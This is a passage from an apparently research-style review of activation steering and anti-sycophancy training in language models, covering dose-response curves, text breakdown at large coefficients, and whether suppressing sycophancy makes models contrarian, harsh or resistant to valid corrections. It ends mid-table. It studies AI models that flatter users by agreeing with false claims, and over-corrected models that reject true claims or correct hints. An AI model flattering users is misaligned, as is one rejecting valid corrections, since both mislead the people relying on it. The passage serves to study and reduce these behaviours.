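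### Five possible shapes

A dose-response curve plots behavior against the coefficient. For steering against sycophancy, it could take at least five shapes, and some curves combine them.

| Shape | As steering gets stronger | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | Sycophancy keeps falling | Each stronger coefficient gives a lower rate |
| Leveling off | Sycophancy falls, then stays put | Stronger steering changes nothing, on a measure that could still fall |
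| Passing neutral | The model starts to dispute claims because the user made them | Its answers still depend on the user's view, but in reverse, even when the user is right |
| Reversal | Sycophancy falls, then rises again | The rise appears in coherent text and on more than one kind of test |
| Breakdown | The text stops making sense | Low coherence, repeated tokens or answers that fit none of the options |

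A trait score cannot fall below zero, so it looks the same whether the behavior levels off or goes past neutral. To tell the two apart, researchers need a test like Buchan's, which uses both true and false claims at several steering coefficients.

A test's format can also make a trait seem to reverse when it hasn't. Yang and colleagues found that extreme steering toward sycophancy made a model answer "Agree" even on items where the sycophantic answer was "Disagree". Its measured sycophancy fell on those items, although its free-form replies were still strongly sycophantic.

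Comparisons with random vectors help show whether an effect depends on the steering direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, vectors for critical roles reduced sycophancy in a Gemma model clearly more than random vectors did once the coefficient reached 1,000, and the gap was widest at 2,000. In a Qwen model, some vectors had already degraded the output at 500. The curves omit the degraded results, so the remaining points are easier to interpret but don't show where breakdown begins.

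Simple rules can catch the crudest breakdowns. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) flags an output if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or has a perplexity above about 148. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model. Perplexity can miss subtler damage, though. Izawa and colleagues found no clear relation between perplexity and the judge's coherence rating in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

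### Why very large coefficients break the text

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a simplified language model in which each concept is a set of tokens, such as lowercase letters, capitals or Greek letters. As the coefficient on a concept's steering vector grows, the concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off. Most of the concept's individual tokens become more likely at first, then less likely as a few tokens take up most of the probability.

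Subtracting the vector has a less obvious effect, which depends on the contrast set. The key quantity is each token's log-odds:

M = (average log probability after trait-showing text) − (average log probability after contrasting text)

Strong subtraction favors the tokens with the lowest M. If the vector is lowercase minus capitals, those tokens are capitals, so strong subtraction pushes the output past neutral to capitals. If the contrast set mixes capitals with Greek letters, subtraction can favor either. Even in this simplified model, strong subtraction therefore leads to a particular opposite only if the contrast set contains one.

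In a real transformer, a normalization step rescales the residual stream before the model turns it into token scores. When c is very large, h + cv is almost entirely cv, and rescaling it gives nearly the same result as rescaling v alone:

token scores → W · norm(v) as c → +∞, and W · norm(−v) as c → −∞

Here W is the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores. The formula no longer includes the prompt, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that, with a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens included "horrifying" and "murderous" for malice, and "brilliant" and "admiring" for sycophancy.

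Small coefficients also increase prediction loss. In the simplified model, the average loss near c = 0 rises in proportion to c², whichever way the vector points, so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples the increase. In experiments on eleven language models, the loss followed the same U shape around zero and leveled off at large coefficients. A judge's ratings of whether the concept was present mostly followed the predicted S-shape, except where punctuation displaced words related to the concept.

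*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the damage as activations leaving the region that the model normally uses. Stronger steering pushes the model harder toward a behavior but also makes it less able to produce anything sensible, so the behavior can rise and then fall. That region can also be curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared moving a model's activations from one weekday to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, along the curve and along a straight line. Following the curve changed the model's answers smoothly and in order, but the straight line strayed far from the normal pattern. Adding a fixed vector also moves activations in a straight line, so increasing the coefficient may not take the model smoothly from a trait through neutral to its opposite.

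### Amplifying 50 behaviors

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and found the rise and fall across a wide range of them. They built the vectors from the usual five pairs of prompts and 20 questions and added them at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the answers for the trait, coherence and relevance.

As the steering coefficient grew, the trait score rose, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. The drop in trait score is therefore much more likely to come from the model's output breaking down than from a change to the opposite trait.

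In one example, Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a prompt asking for humor, added a humor vector and asked how to recycle household items.

| Coefficient | Humor score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At a coefficient of 2.5, the answer consisted largely of the word "like", yet it scored 55.9 for humor. A reader who saw only the trait score might think the reply was moderately funny. The same coefficients had a different effect on a defeatist persona, whose trait score on one question kept rising from 53.8 to 95.8 as coherence fell from 89.5 to 37.1. The peak of an inverted U can therefore lie outside the tested range.

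Bas and Novak found that the curve varied with the type of behavior. Persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegan advocates, and stylistic habits peaked highest, at modest coefficients. A minority of behaviors, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering. Personality traits and misaligned behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination, peaked lower and declined sooner, and imitations of public figures did worst.

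That ranking is less certain than the overall shape. When Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, steered personality traits averaged 90.8 and misaligned behaviors 71.3, both above the 67.1 for archetypes. Public figures still scored low, at 51.4.

The curve also depends partly on the quality of the vector. Vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples could be applied more strongly before output quality collapsed. A larger separation between the contrasting examples did not predict better steering (correlation −0.045).

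All of these coefficients were positive, so the 50 behaviors are good evidence about pushing a model too far toward a trait, but they don't show what happens when developers push it away from one.

### Suppression keeps the text readable for longer

Izawa and colleagues used steering to amplify and suppress six personas (malice, sycophancy, hallucination, humor, passion and defeatism) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Coherence collapsed at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it, though excessive suppression also degraded coherence. The pattern held for all six personas in both models.

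One proposed explanation for the difference between amplifying and suppressing a trait is how unusual the resulting text is. Amplification pushes the model toward extreme responses that it rarely produces, while suppression initially pushes it toward ordinary ones.

Because of this asymmetry, developers who want to remove a trait can steer harder before the text visibly fails, which leaves more room for a model to be over-corrected while still fluent. Even when the text does fail, the failure may show up late in IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, because scores fell only modestly and at larger coefficients than coherence did.

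The coefficient at which text becomes incoherent also depends on where the vector is added. Izawa and colleagues got the best trade-off between trait control and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons by steering only three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens. Steering the residual stream affects everything it carries, so some of the incoherence may come from steering there rather than from changing the trait.

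### Controlling sycophancy in both directions

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, looked for a way to raise or lower sycophancy predictably, partly because removing it entirely could make a model needlessly adversarial. They tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about language tasks, feedback and mathematics.

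In each item, the user suggests an option other than the one the model chooses when nobody offers an opinion. An answer counts as honest if the model keeps its own choice, sycophantic if it switches to the user's, and "other" if it does neither.

They first tried standard vector addition. The table gives the percentage of honest answers at some of the strengths they tested. Negative strengths steer the model away from sycophancy.

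| Strength | Gemma, language tasks | Gemma, feedback | Gemma, mathematics | Qwen, language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −180 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 45.7 | 23.2 |
| −150 | 21.5 | 82.8 | 42.9 | 23.2 |
| −80 | 47.6 | 75.9 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| 0 | 39.0 | 75.0 | 24.3 | 25.6 |
| +120 | 13.4 | 74.1 | 15.7 | 26.8 |
| +180 | 23.2 | 0.9 | 45.7 | 26.8 |

On language tasks, moderate steering against sycophancy raised Gemma's share of honest answers from 39.0% to 47.6%, but at a coefficient of −150 that share fell to 21.5%, and the other 78.5% of answers were sycophantic. The model was still choosing between the options, so it had not obviously broken down. It had not become contrarian either, since a contrarian model would have rejected the user's suggestions more often.

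Steering had different effects in the other columns. On feedback, steering away from sycophancy increased honesty, while steering toward it at +180 caused breakdown, with more than half the answers falling into "other". On mathematics, −180 and +180 gave identical results, which suggests that disruption mattered more there than the direction of steering. Qwen barely responded to steering on language tasks.

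Chen and colleagues summarize each method with Spearman's rank correlation between steering strength and honesty, which measures how consistently one rises or falls as the other rises. It ranges from −1 to +1, and a value near 0 means there is no consistent order. Positive strengths pushed toward sycophancy, so perfect control would have given −1. Vector addition averaged −0.12 across nine combinations of model and dataset, which indicates unreliable control, not a general reversal. Individual correlations ranged from about −0.8 for Gemma on feedback to +0.8 for Llama on feedback, where honesty varied by only about five points.

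Their alternative, PCA-guided activation scaling, stretches or shrinks activations instead of adding a fixed vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. The method works as follows:

1. Take 200 multiple-choice questions and find the option the model picks without a user's opinion. Choose a different option for the user to suggest.
2. Write two versions of each question, both ending in "Answer: (A)". Put the user's option at A in the first and the model's own choice at A in the second. The final tokens match, so the letter itself can't explain the difference in activations.
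3. Record the activations near the end of both versions at one layer and subtract them. Call the average difference μ. Standard vector addition uses this average as its vector.
4. Subtract μ from each of the 200 differences and use PCA to find the 100 or 150 directions along which the remainders vary most.
5. While the model generates text, subtract μ from each activation at that layer and split the result into a part along those directions, s, and a remainder, r. Then replace the activation with

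h′ = μ + β²s + βr

Setting β to 1 changes nothing. At 1.5, the method multiplies s by 2.25 and r by 1.5; at 0.5, it multiplies them by 0.25 and 0.5. Raising β generally made the models more honest, and lowering it made them more sycophantic.

Nothing in the formula points toward honesty, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism. One clue is that s made up a slightly larger share of the activation in the honest answers than in the sycophantic ones (54% against 46% in Qwen). Raising β increases that share, which may make the activations more like those from honest answers.

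| Method | What it does | Average rank correlation | Average largest fall in sycophancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | Adds a fixed vector | −0.12 | 13.2 |
| Angular steering | Rotates activations within a plane | −0.29 | 2.0 |
| Conceptor steering | Reweights many directions with a fixed matrix | −0.23 | 9.6 |
| Few-shot prompting | Adds example conversations to the prompt | +0.46 | 13.4 |
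| PCA-guided scaling | Stretches or shrinks activations | +0.92 | 15.4 |

The new method improved on vector addition mainly by being more predictable. Its largest reduction in sycophancy was only 2.2 points greater on average, but its effects came in a much more consistent order.

That order depended heavily on the settings. Replacing β² with β^2.5 lowered the correlation to +0.14, and using a less suitable layer lowered it to +0.18. Keeping only the part along the PCA directions appeared to reduce sycophancy by 35.8 points, more than twice as much as the full method, but much of that apparent reduction came from answers breaking down. In several cases at β = 1.8, almost all the answers had become "other".

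The main tests used only multiple-choice items and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A small test with free-form answers gave a similar correlation, +0.94, but it had only 30 examples per setting and excluded answers that the judge found unclear. Because the user's suggestion in the multiple-choice items always differs from the model's own choice, a model that rejected every suggestion could look perfectly honest. The correlation of +0.92 therefore shows that β controls how often models resist suggestions, but it doesn't show whether they still accept good ones.

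### Is passing neutral the usual result?

Some behaviors disappear under steering without an opposite taking their place. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five traits in a model that could use tools and ask the user questions. Steering for autonomy and deference became more effective as the coefficient grew, until its effectiveness dropped sharply. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, but strong steering produced a new, stable pattern of behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, and no coefficient led it to do something else.

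*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives the clearest example of steering past neutral. Subtracting a sycophancy vector at a coefficient of 10 produced what the paper calls "forced contrarianism". Asked to confirm an elementary mathematical truth, the model began its reply with "No" and then said it was unable to disagree. When a user wanted support in a dispute with a friend, the model declined to take sides without hearing the friend's account.

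These replies are examples and don't show how often the behavior occurs, and the label may be too strong. The reply to the math question avoids a plain yes but doesn't dispute the fact, which fits indiscriminate suppression better than an opposite disposition. The reply that declines to judge a dispute after hearing one side could simply be good advice.

Increasing the steering coefficient can push a model past neutral toward the opposite trait, but this is one of several possible outcomes, and there is too little evidence to call it common. It is most plausible when developers subtract a vector built by contrasting the trait with a clear opposite, using a coefficient large enough to change behavior but not so large that the text becomes incoherent.

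## Does steering against sycophancy make a model contrarian or harsh?

Steering against sycophancy can make a model less willing to agree with true statements, but experiments so far haven't shown a model disputing claims because the user made them. There is less evidence about harshness. In one experiment, steering against sycophancy reduced a model's warm answers by more than half. In another, a model became harsher when researchers steered it away from positive emotions.

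All of this evidence comes from inference-time steering, so it doesn't show what a preventatively steered model would learn. This steering is meant to push sycophancy below its starting level, so a past-baseline shift is unsurprising. It is unclear whether the model also shows indiscriminate suppression or an opposite disposition.

### Why the vector carries agreement in general

Researchers usually build a sycophancy vector by comparing answers that agree with a user with answers that don't. Yang and colleagues used 450 questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Each question begins with a user describing their background and opinions, and offers two answers, A and B. They took the model's activations on the letter that matched the user's opinion and subtracted its activations on the other letter. The two texts differ only in that letter, so the subtraction cancels out the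 topic and wording.

Most of these questions have no agreed answer, however, so the contrast can't separate agreeing to please the user from agreeing because the user is right. Suppose that a sycophantic answer adds two things to the residual stream: Y for saying yes and D for deferring to the user. If disagreeing answers contain neither, then

vector = (Y + D) − 0 = Y + D

Subtracting this vector removes the deference, but it also removes some of the Y that the model needs to confirm that the Earth is round. To isolate D, researchers would have to compare agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones:

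vector = (Y + D) − Y = D

Real activations won't divide this neatly.

### Testing both sides of a topic

Buchan tested whether a standard steering vector affects only sycophancy. The 50 test items were pairs of opposing statements on 25 topics. Some topics were matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Others were matters of opinion, such as remote work, on which training might have given the model a preference. There were also common misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. The last six were settled facts, including the shape of the Earth.

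Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play a friend in a casual conversation, gave it the user's view, and asked for a yes or no with an explanation. The model answered each item 20 times. Buchan built the vector from only some of the topics and added it at layer 8.

Testing both sides of a topic prevents a stable opinion from looking like sycophancy. The unsteered model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it seems to have preferred books. Buchan counted agreement on a topic as sycophancy only if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics met this threshold, most of them matters of taste.

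The test compares three hypotheses about what the vector does:

| Hypothesis | Sycophantic agreement | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| It targets deference to the user | Falls | Stays the same |
| It pushes the model toward "no" regardless of content | Falls | Falls equally |
| It suppresses agreement in general, but some kinds resist more | Falls | Falls by a different amount |

The results fit the last hypothesis. At a coefficient of 2, agreement fell by 89% on sycophantic items, from a starting rate of 93.2%, and by 14% on true factual claims, from 95.7%. The starting rates were too close to explain the difference. Agreement with false factual claims started below 6% and stayed there.

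Across all six true claims, the drop was 20%. The smaller figure appears to leave out the claim that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the unsteered model accepted only 55% of the time. Steering therefore probably reduced agreement with true claims more where the model was less sure to begin with.

Weaker steering gave a better trade-off. Raising the steering coefficient from 1 to 2 lowered sycophantic agreement from 33% to 9% and agreement with true claims from 78% to 72%. But most of the drop on true claims had already happened at a coefficient of 1, since average agreement with the six claims started at about 89%.

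Buchan could also predict which topics would change most. For each topic, the lower of the two unsteered agreement rates measures how readily the model agreed with either side. This rate's correlation with the effect of steering was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. One exception was the ethics of zoos, where the model agreed with each side at least 73% of the time. That predicted a drop of 72%, but agreement fell by only 24%.

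This is indiscriminate suppression rather than a contrarian disposition, since a consistently contrarian model would not have affirmed 72% of true claims. The steered model tended to reject both "cats are better" and "dogs are better", as a contrarian would, but the unsteered model did the same when Buchan removed the casual-friend framing, and a "no" to both may only mean that neither pet is better.

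Buchan tested that framing on three sycophantic topics and three true claims, with a coefficient of 1. The table gives agreement rates before and after steering.

| Prompt | Sycophantic topics | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3% → 41.1% | 100% → 96.6% |
| Neutral question | 5.0% → 0% | 100% → 70.0% |
| Expert assessment | 1.7% → 1.7% | 100% → 93.3% |

With a neutral question, the model was barely sycophantic before steering, yet steering lowered its agreement with true claims by 30 points. Buchan suggests that the friendly setting partly protected against this drop. If so, the 14% figure may understate the drop in ordinary use.

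However, the neutral result comes from about 30 answers to three claims. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) criticizes earlier research on sycophancy steering for not using statistics that group answers by question. Twenty answers about the shape of the Earth are not 20 independent tests of factual agreement, so the effective sample size for Buchan's main result on true claims is closer to six than to 120.

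On a subset of items, a random control vector produced a gap of only 7.3 points between the sycophantic and factual drops, compared with 74.6 for the real vector. The pattern therefore depends on what the vector represents. We don't know whether it holds in other models. Buchan tried Mistral-7B-Instruct, but steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful comparison.

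### Does the model distinguish the two kinds of agreement?

The model seems to represent sycophantic and factual agreement differently, even though the vector affects both. Buchan collected activations from 149 cases of sycophantic agreement and 54 of factual agreement, and found the ten directions along which each group varied most. The two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.153, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (spanning the same space). Random splits of the same activations had an average similarity of 0.317.

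The steering vector overlapped about equally with the sycophantic directions (31% of its squared length) and the factual directions (33%). Buchan describes the distinction between the two as readable from the activations but not "writable" with this vector. Part of the distinction may come from subject matter, though, because the sycophantic cases were mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, and the factual ones about science and history.

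*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* makes a cleaner comparison because it presents the same problem with both a right and a wrong claim from the user. To rule out agreement caused by ignorance of the answer, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions on which the model strongly preferred the right answer and gave it in at least 80% of 50 attempts. Their vector for sycophantic agreement compares sycophantically agreeing responses with all the others, including genuine agreement, so it should contain less of Y.

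In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly orthogonal by layer 25 (about 0.07). The same general pattern appeared in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

Buchan may therefore have steered at too early a layer, before the model had separated the two kinds of agreement. But Buchan found the same lack of precision at layer 16 and almost no effect at layer 24, so a later layer may help only if the vector also comes from a better contrast. Buchan suggests two other explanations. The distinction might sit in a few attention heads and become blurred when their output joins the residual stream. If so, steering those heads directly should work better. Or the distinction might emerge only as the model writes its reply, and then steering heads at a single layer wouldn't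 help.

The steering results in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* are encouraging, but they mostly concern adding sycophancy rather than removing it. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim on the filtered questions, so there was little sycophancy to remove, and the researchers added the vector instead. Averaged over layers, this changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points in Qwen3-30B. It also affected genuine agreement and praise, but the larger of these two side effects averaged 1.0 point.

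A harder test was based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced sycophantic agreement from 49.8% to 45.3% and genuine agreement from 6.2% to 6.0%, relative drops of about 9% and 3%. Subtracting the vectors for genuine agreement and for praise at the same strength changed sycophancy by only 0.2 points, so the effect was specific to the sycophancy vector.

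This test shows no clear over-correction, but it could hardly have detected a large one, because genuine agreement was already too low to fall much and more than 90% of the sycophancy remained. Buchan's vector removed almost all the sycophancy on the selected topics. Nobody knows whether the more selective vector would stay selective if it removed that much.

### Avoiding a plain "yes"

A yes-or-no test can also exaggerate the loss of factual agreement. In the "forced contrarianism" described in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, the steered model answered "No" when asked to confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, but went on to call the equation a mathematical fact.

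The researchers also describe double negatives, defensive rephrasing and needless opposition, but they give no rates.

The researchers' own benchmark suggests that steering hadn't reversed the model's preferences. They took the log probability of an answer that matched the user's opinion and subtracted that of an answer that didn't. Steering lowered this difference from 1.529 to 0.632 at a coefficient of −10, and to 0.244 at −20, where the researchers saw brittle and sometimes contrarian text. Both values are still positive, so on average the model still favored the user's opinion.

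A model that avoids the word "yes" but still leans toward the user's view is not contrarian in any useful sense. The suppression was indiscriminate, because in the arithmetic example this model retained the fact but lost a straightforward way to confirm it.

Buchan's scoring would have counted that reply as disagreement, because it treats an opening "yes" or "no" as the answer regardless of what follows. This rule determined the score for 67% of the unsteered and steered replies. Some of the drop in agreement may therefore come from replies that went on to state the correct fact.

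### Can a steered model keep its facts straight?

*Playing Devil's Advocate* scores replies the opposite way, by checking whether the correct fact appears anywhere in the visible reply. Kelkar and colleagues tested whether vectors made for general roles could reduce sycophancy without any examples of it. They took vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge from an existing library, where each vector is the model's activations while playing the role minus its ordinary activations. They compared these with a standard sycophancy vector made from about 2,000 pairs of answers.

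The main test had 300 philosophy questions, each shown with its two options in both orders. The researchers used half of the questions to choose steering strengths and tested mostly on the other half. They measured each vector's effect by the log-probability difference between the sycophantic and independent answers. Vectors for three critical roles averaged 68% of the standard vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Vectors for conformist roles had weak and inconsistent effects.

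To look for over-correction, they gave the Qwen model eight true and eight false factual claims.

| Steering | Change in sycophantic choices, in points | Correct facts, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 16 |
| Toward Skeptic | −18.1 | 16 |
| Toward Judge | −4.4 | 16 |
| Toward Devil's Advocate | −16.6 | 13, with 3 unclear |
| Away from sycophancy, standard vector | −20.9 | 16 |

The results for Skeptic and the standard vector are the most useful because both reduced sycophancy substantially without producing a detectable factual error. Judge also produced no detectable factual error, but the model still chose the sycophantic answer about 80% of the time, so the change was smaller and less likely to cause harm.

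The grading is weak. One AI reviewer marked the replies after the experiment and was not blinded to which vector had produced each one. It worked from saved excerpts, and 99 of the 144 were cut off at 500 characters. It gave credit for the correct fact even if a reply also seemed to agree with a false premise. An earlier keyword count had given the standard vector only 9 out of 16, compared with 12 for the unsteered model, but it made obvious mistakes, such as classing an explicit agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging.

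The sample is also small. If steering made a model fail on 14% of true claims, and the failures were independent, the model would still get all eight right about 30% of the time, so a perfect score on these probes does not rule out a loss as large as the one Buchan found.

The critical roles clearly lowered sycophancy more than random vectors did in Gemma, but the difference is less clear in Qwen, the model that answered the factual probes. Random vectors lowered Qwen's sycophancy score by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91 between vectors. The skeptic role lowered it by 1.82, only about 1.2 standard deviations more than the random average. The random vector used in the factual probes was also ten times as strong as the role vectors and produced repetitive nonsense on all 16 claims, so it doesn't show what a random vector of ordinary strength would do.

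The probes are evidence against the idea that steering makes models deny facts in general, but they are weaker evidence about whether models remain willing to agree. In one printed example, the Skeptic vector made Gemma say it "must respectfully disagree" with a user who was presenting an argument as John Locke. Its wording became more contrarian, but its recorded choice between the two options didn't change.

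### Changing an answer for a good reason

A model can remain factually accurate and still become too resistant to changing its answers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compare two reasons for changing an answer. A model yields if it abandons a correct answer because the user questions it without offering evidence. It updates if it corrects a wrong answer after seeing a reference note. Before any steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yielded in 70.5% of the relevant cases and updated in 60.7%, averaged over four datasets.

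The researchers built a steering direction for each behavior and found that the two pointed partly the same way. If u and w are the directions for yielding and updating, each of length one, and θ is the angle between them, then subtracting cu moves the model's position along w by

−c cos θ

When the directions for yielding and updating have a positive cosine, pushing a model against yielding also pushes it against updating. Ma and colleagues found this trade-off with both activation steering and training. Removing the overlap between the directions before steering made the change modestly more selective on TruthfulQA, though the improvement depended on the model.

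This is also indiscriminate suppression, but here the model becomes less responsive to evidence rather than less willing to agree with true claims. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4–46.7% of valid corrections. Neither result shows that a model rejects corrections because they come from the user. That would require evidence that steering makes the model more resistant to a user's note than to the same note from another source.

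### Warmth and harshness

A model can disagree without being harsh, just as a doctor can kindly tell a patient that a home remedy won't work. It can also be rude while agreeing with everything a user says, so measuring harshness requires a rating of tone that doesn't depend on whether the model agrees.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, measured warmth separately while steering against sycophancy. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B Chat and used language models to write warmth examples. The table shows what percentage of responses were sycophantic and what percentage were warm.

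| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Away from sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Away from sycophancy and toward warmth, ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, with the vectors' overlap removed | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector removed a larger share of the warmth than of the sycophancy, probably because the two vectors point in similar directions, so moving the model along one also moves it along the other. Ogasawara and colleagues reduced this interference by changing the coordinates so that each trait had its own axis. This recovered some of the warmth, but it remained well below its original 61.5%. They think some of the remaining loss reflects a real connection between warmth and sycophancy.

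The loss of warmth is a form of indiscriminate suppression, since a supportive tone can be appropriate even when agreement is not. But it doesn't show that the model has become harsh, because the warmth score doesn't distinguish neutral replies from cold ones.

*The Geometry of Yes* measures harshness separately from disagreement. A judge model labeled each reply's stance as sycophantic, appropriate or a refusal, and its tone as warm, neutral or harsh. Harsh meant cold, dismissive or condescending, and plain politeness counted as neutral. The test used 100 prompts on subjects such as delusions, bad business ideas and faulty code, each with a single-turn version and one in which the user pushed back.

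The experiment, however, steered emotions rather than sycophancy itself. The researchers built a vector from stories about happiness, love and pride, and applied it to Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B IT. Adding the vector made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Subtracting it at high strength made Qwen harsher as its sycophancy collapsed, but Gemma showed no harshness at any setting. Gemma became unstable at lower steering strengths, so the researchers tested it over a narrower range, which may partly explain the difference between the models.

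Adding a vector for approval-seeking and people-pleasing, with the part it shared with positive emotion removed, lowered sycophancy while the replies stayed warm. In Qwen, the sycophancy rate fell only from around 20% without steering to about 18%. Though small, this effect suggests that lower sycophancy need not come with a harsher tone.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, a classifier rated the model's descriptions of the user as negative, neutral or positive, so it would also have detected an insult. But Vennemeyer and colleagues used it while adding the vector for sycophantic agreement, not while subtracting it. A direct test for harshness would subtract that vector, label stance and tone separately as in *The Geometry of Yes*, and include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

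## Does training on anti-sycophancy examples make a model reject valid corrections?

Training a model to resist users often makes it reject valid corrections too, especially when every training example rewards holding firm. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found that such training lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted another speaker's correct answer from 59.2% to 19.4%. Adding examples where the model should change its mind prevented this drop in their experiment but has worked less reliably elsewhere.

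In the training experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on example responses, on preferences between responses, or with rewards for good answers. None used preventative steering, but the experiments are still relevant to it because they also make lasting changes to the weights. The cause of any over-correction is different, though. Anti-sycophancy training has no vector to remove, so a model over-corrects by learning too crude a rule from its examples.

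### Stubborn and contrarian models

Suppose that in every training example a user disputes a correct answer and the preferred response keeps it. A model could fit this data by judging each claim on its merits, by never changing its answer, or by opposing whatever the user says. All three rules lead to the same response, so the data does not favor one over another.

| Situation | Judges the claim | Stubborn | Contrarian |
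|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right and the user disputes it | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |
| The model is wrong and the user corrects it | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |
| The model is right and the user agrees | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Disputes or drops its answer |

Testing a model with valid corrections can therefore reveal over-correction, but it can't show whether the model is stubborn or contrarian. Telling these apart requires also testing how the model responds to users who agree with it, which the training experiments don't do. The results of those experiments are mostly evidence of indiscriminate suppression.

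### A test with no baseline

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) directly tests for over-correction. Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly and added a hint in which the user suggested the correct answer but said "I am not sure". The table gives the percentage of hints the models accepted.

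| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting to think step by step, no training | 75.2 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy examples | 35.2 | 27.4 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards right final answers | 47.8 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.6 |

SMART is the method the paper introduces. It explores many lines of reasoning for each question and scores each step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the right answer:

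reward for a step = uncertainty before the step − uncertainty after it

Reinforcement learning then rewards useful steps as well as a right final answer.

Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the original models accepted the same hints without step-by-step prompting, so the size of the over-correction is unknown. The closest available baseline is the original models with that prompting. If they would have accepted about as many hints without it, fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy examples lowered the acceptance rate by 27 to 40 points. This estimate may be too high, because thinking step by step can also lead a model to rationalize whatever the user has said.

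It's also debatable whether rejecting such a hint is a mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that researchers should judge a change of mind by the evidence the model had, not by whether the new answer is right. A hesitant guess is weak evidence, so rejecting some of these hints may have been reasonable, though a model that is itself unsure has good reason to consider even a guess.

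When users included a false claim in their question, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 11.5% of the time before training, 21.6% after fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy examples and 50.3% after SMART. The SMART model also accepted more of the correct hints, so reducing sycophancy does not necessarily make a model reject valid corrections.

### Training on one side or both

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues do report a baseline. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with one prompted to persuade and the other prompted to be either receptive or resistant. Each turn branched into several alternatives, which produced a tree of possible conversations. They scored each turn by whether it gave a right answer and by how many right answers followed from it:

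score of a turn = (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) + scores of the replies that branch from it

They built preference pairs by comparing alternative replies at the same point in a conversation. They trained some models only on pairs where resisting was better, and others on an equal mix of those and pairs where accepting was better. In half of the test cases, the model had given a right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one, while in the other half the model had given a wrong answer and the other speaker argued for the right one. The table shows the percentage of cases in each half where the model ended with the right answer.

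| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| | Resisting only | 64.7 | 22.4 |
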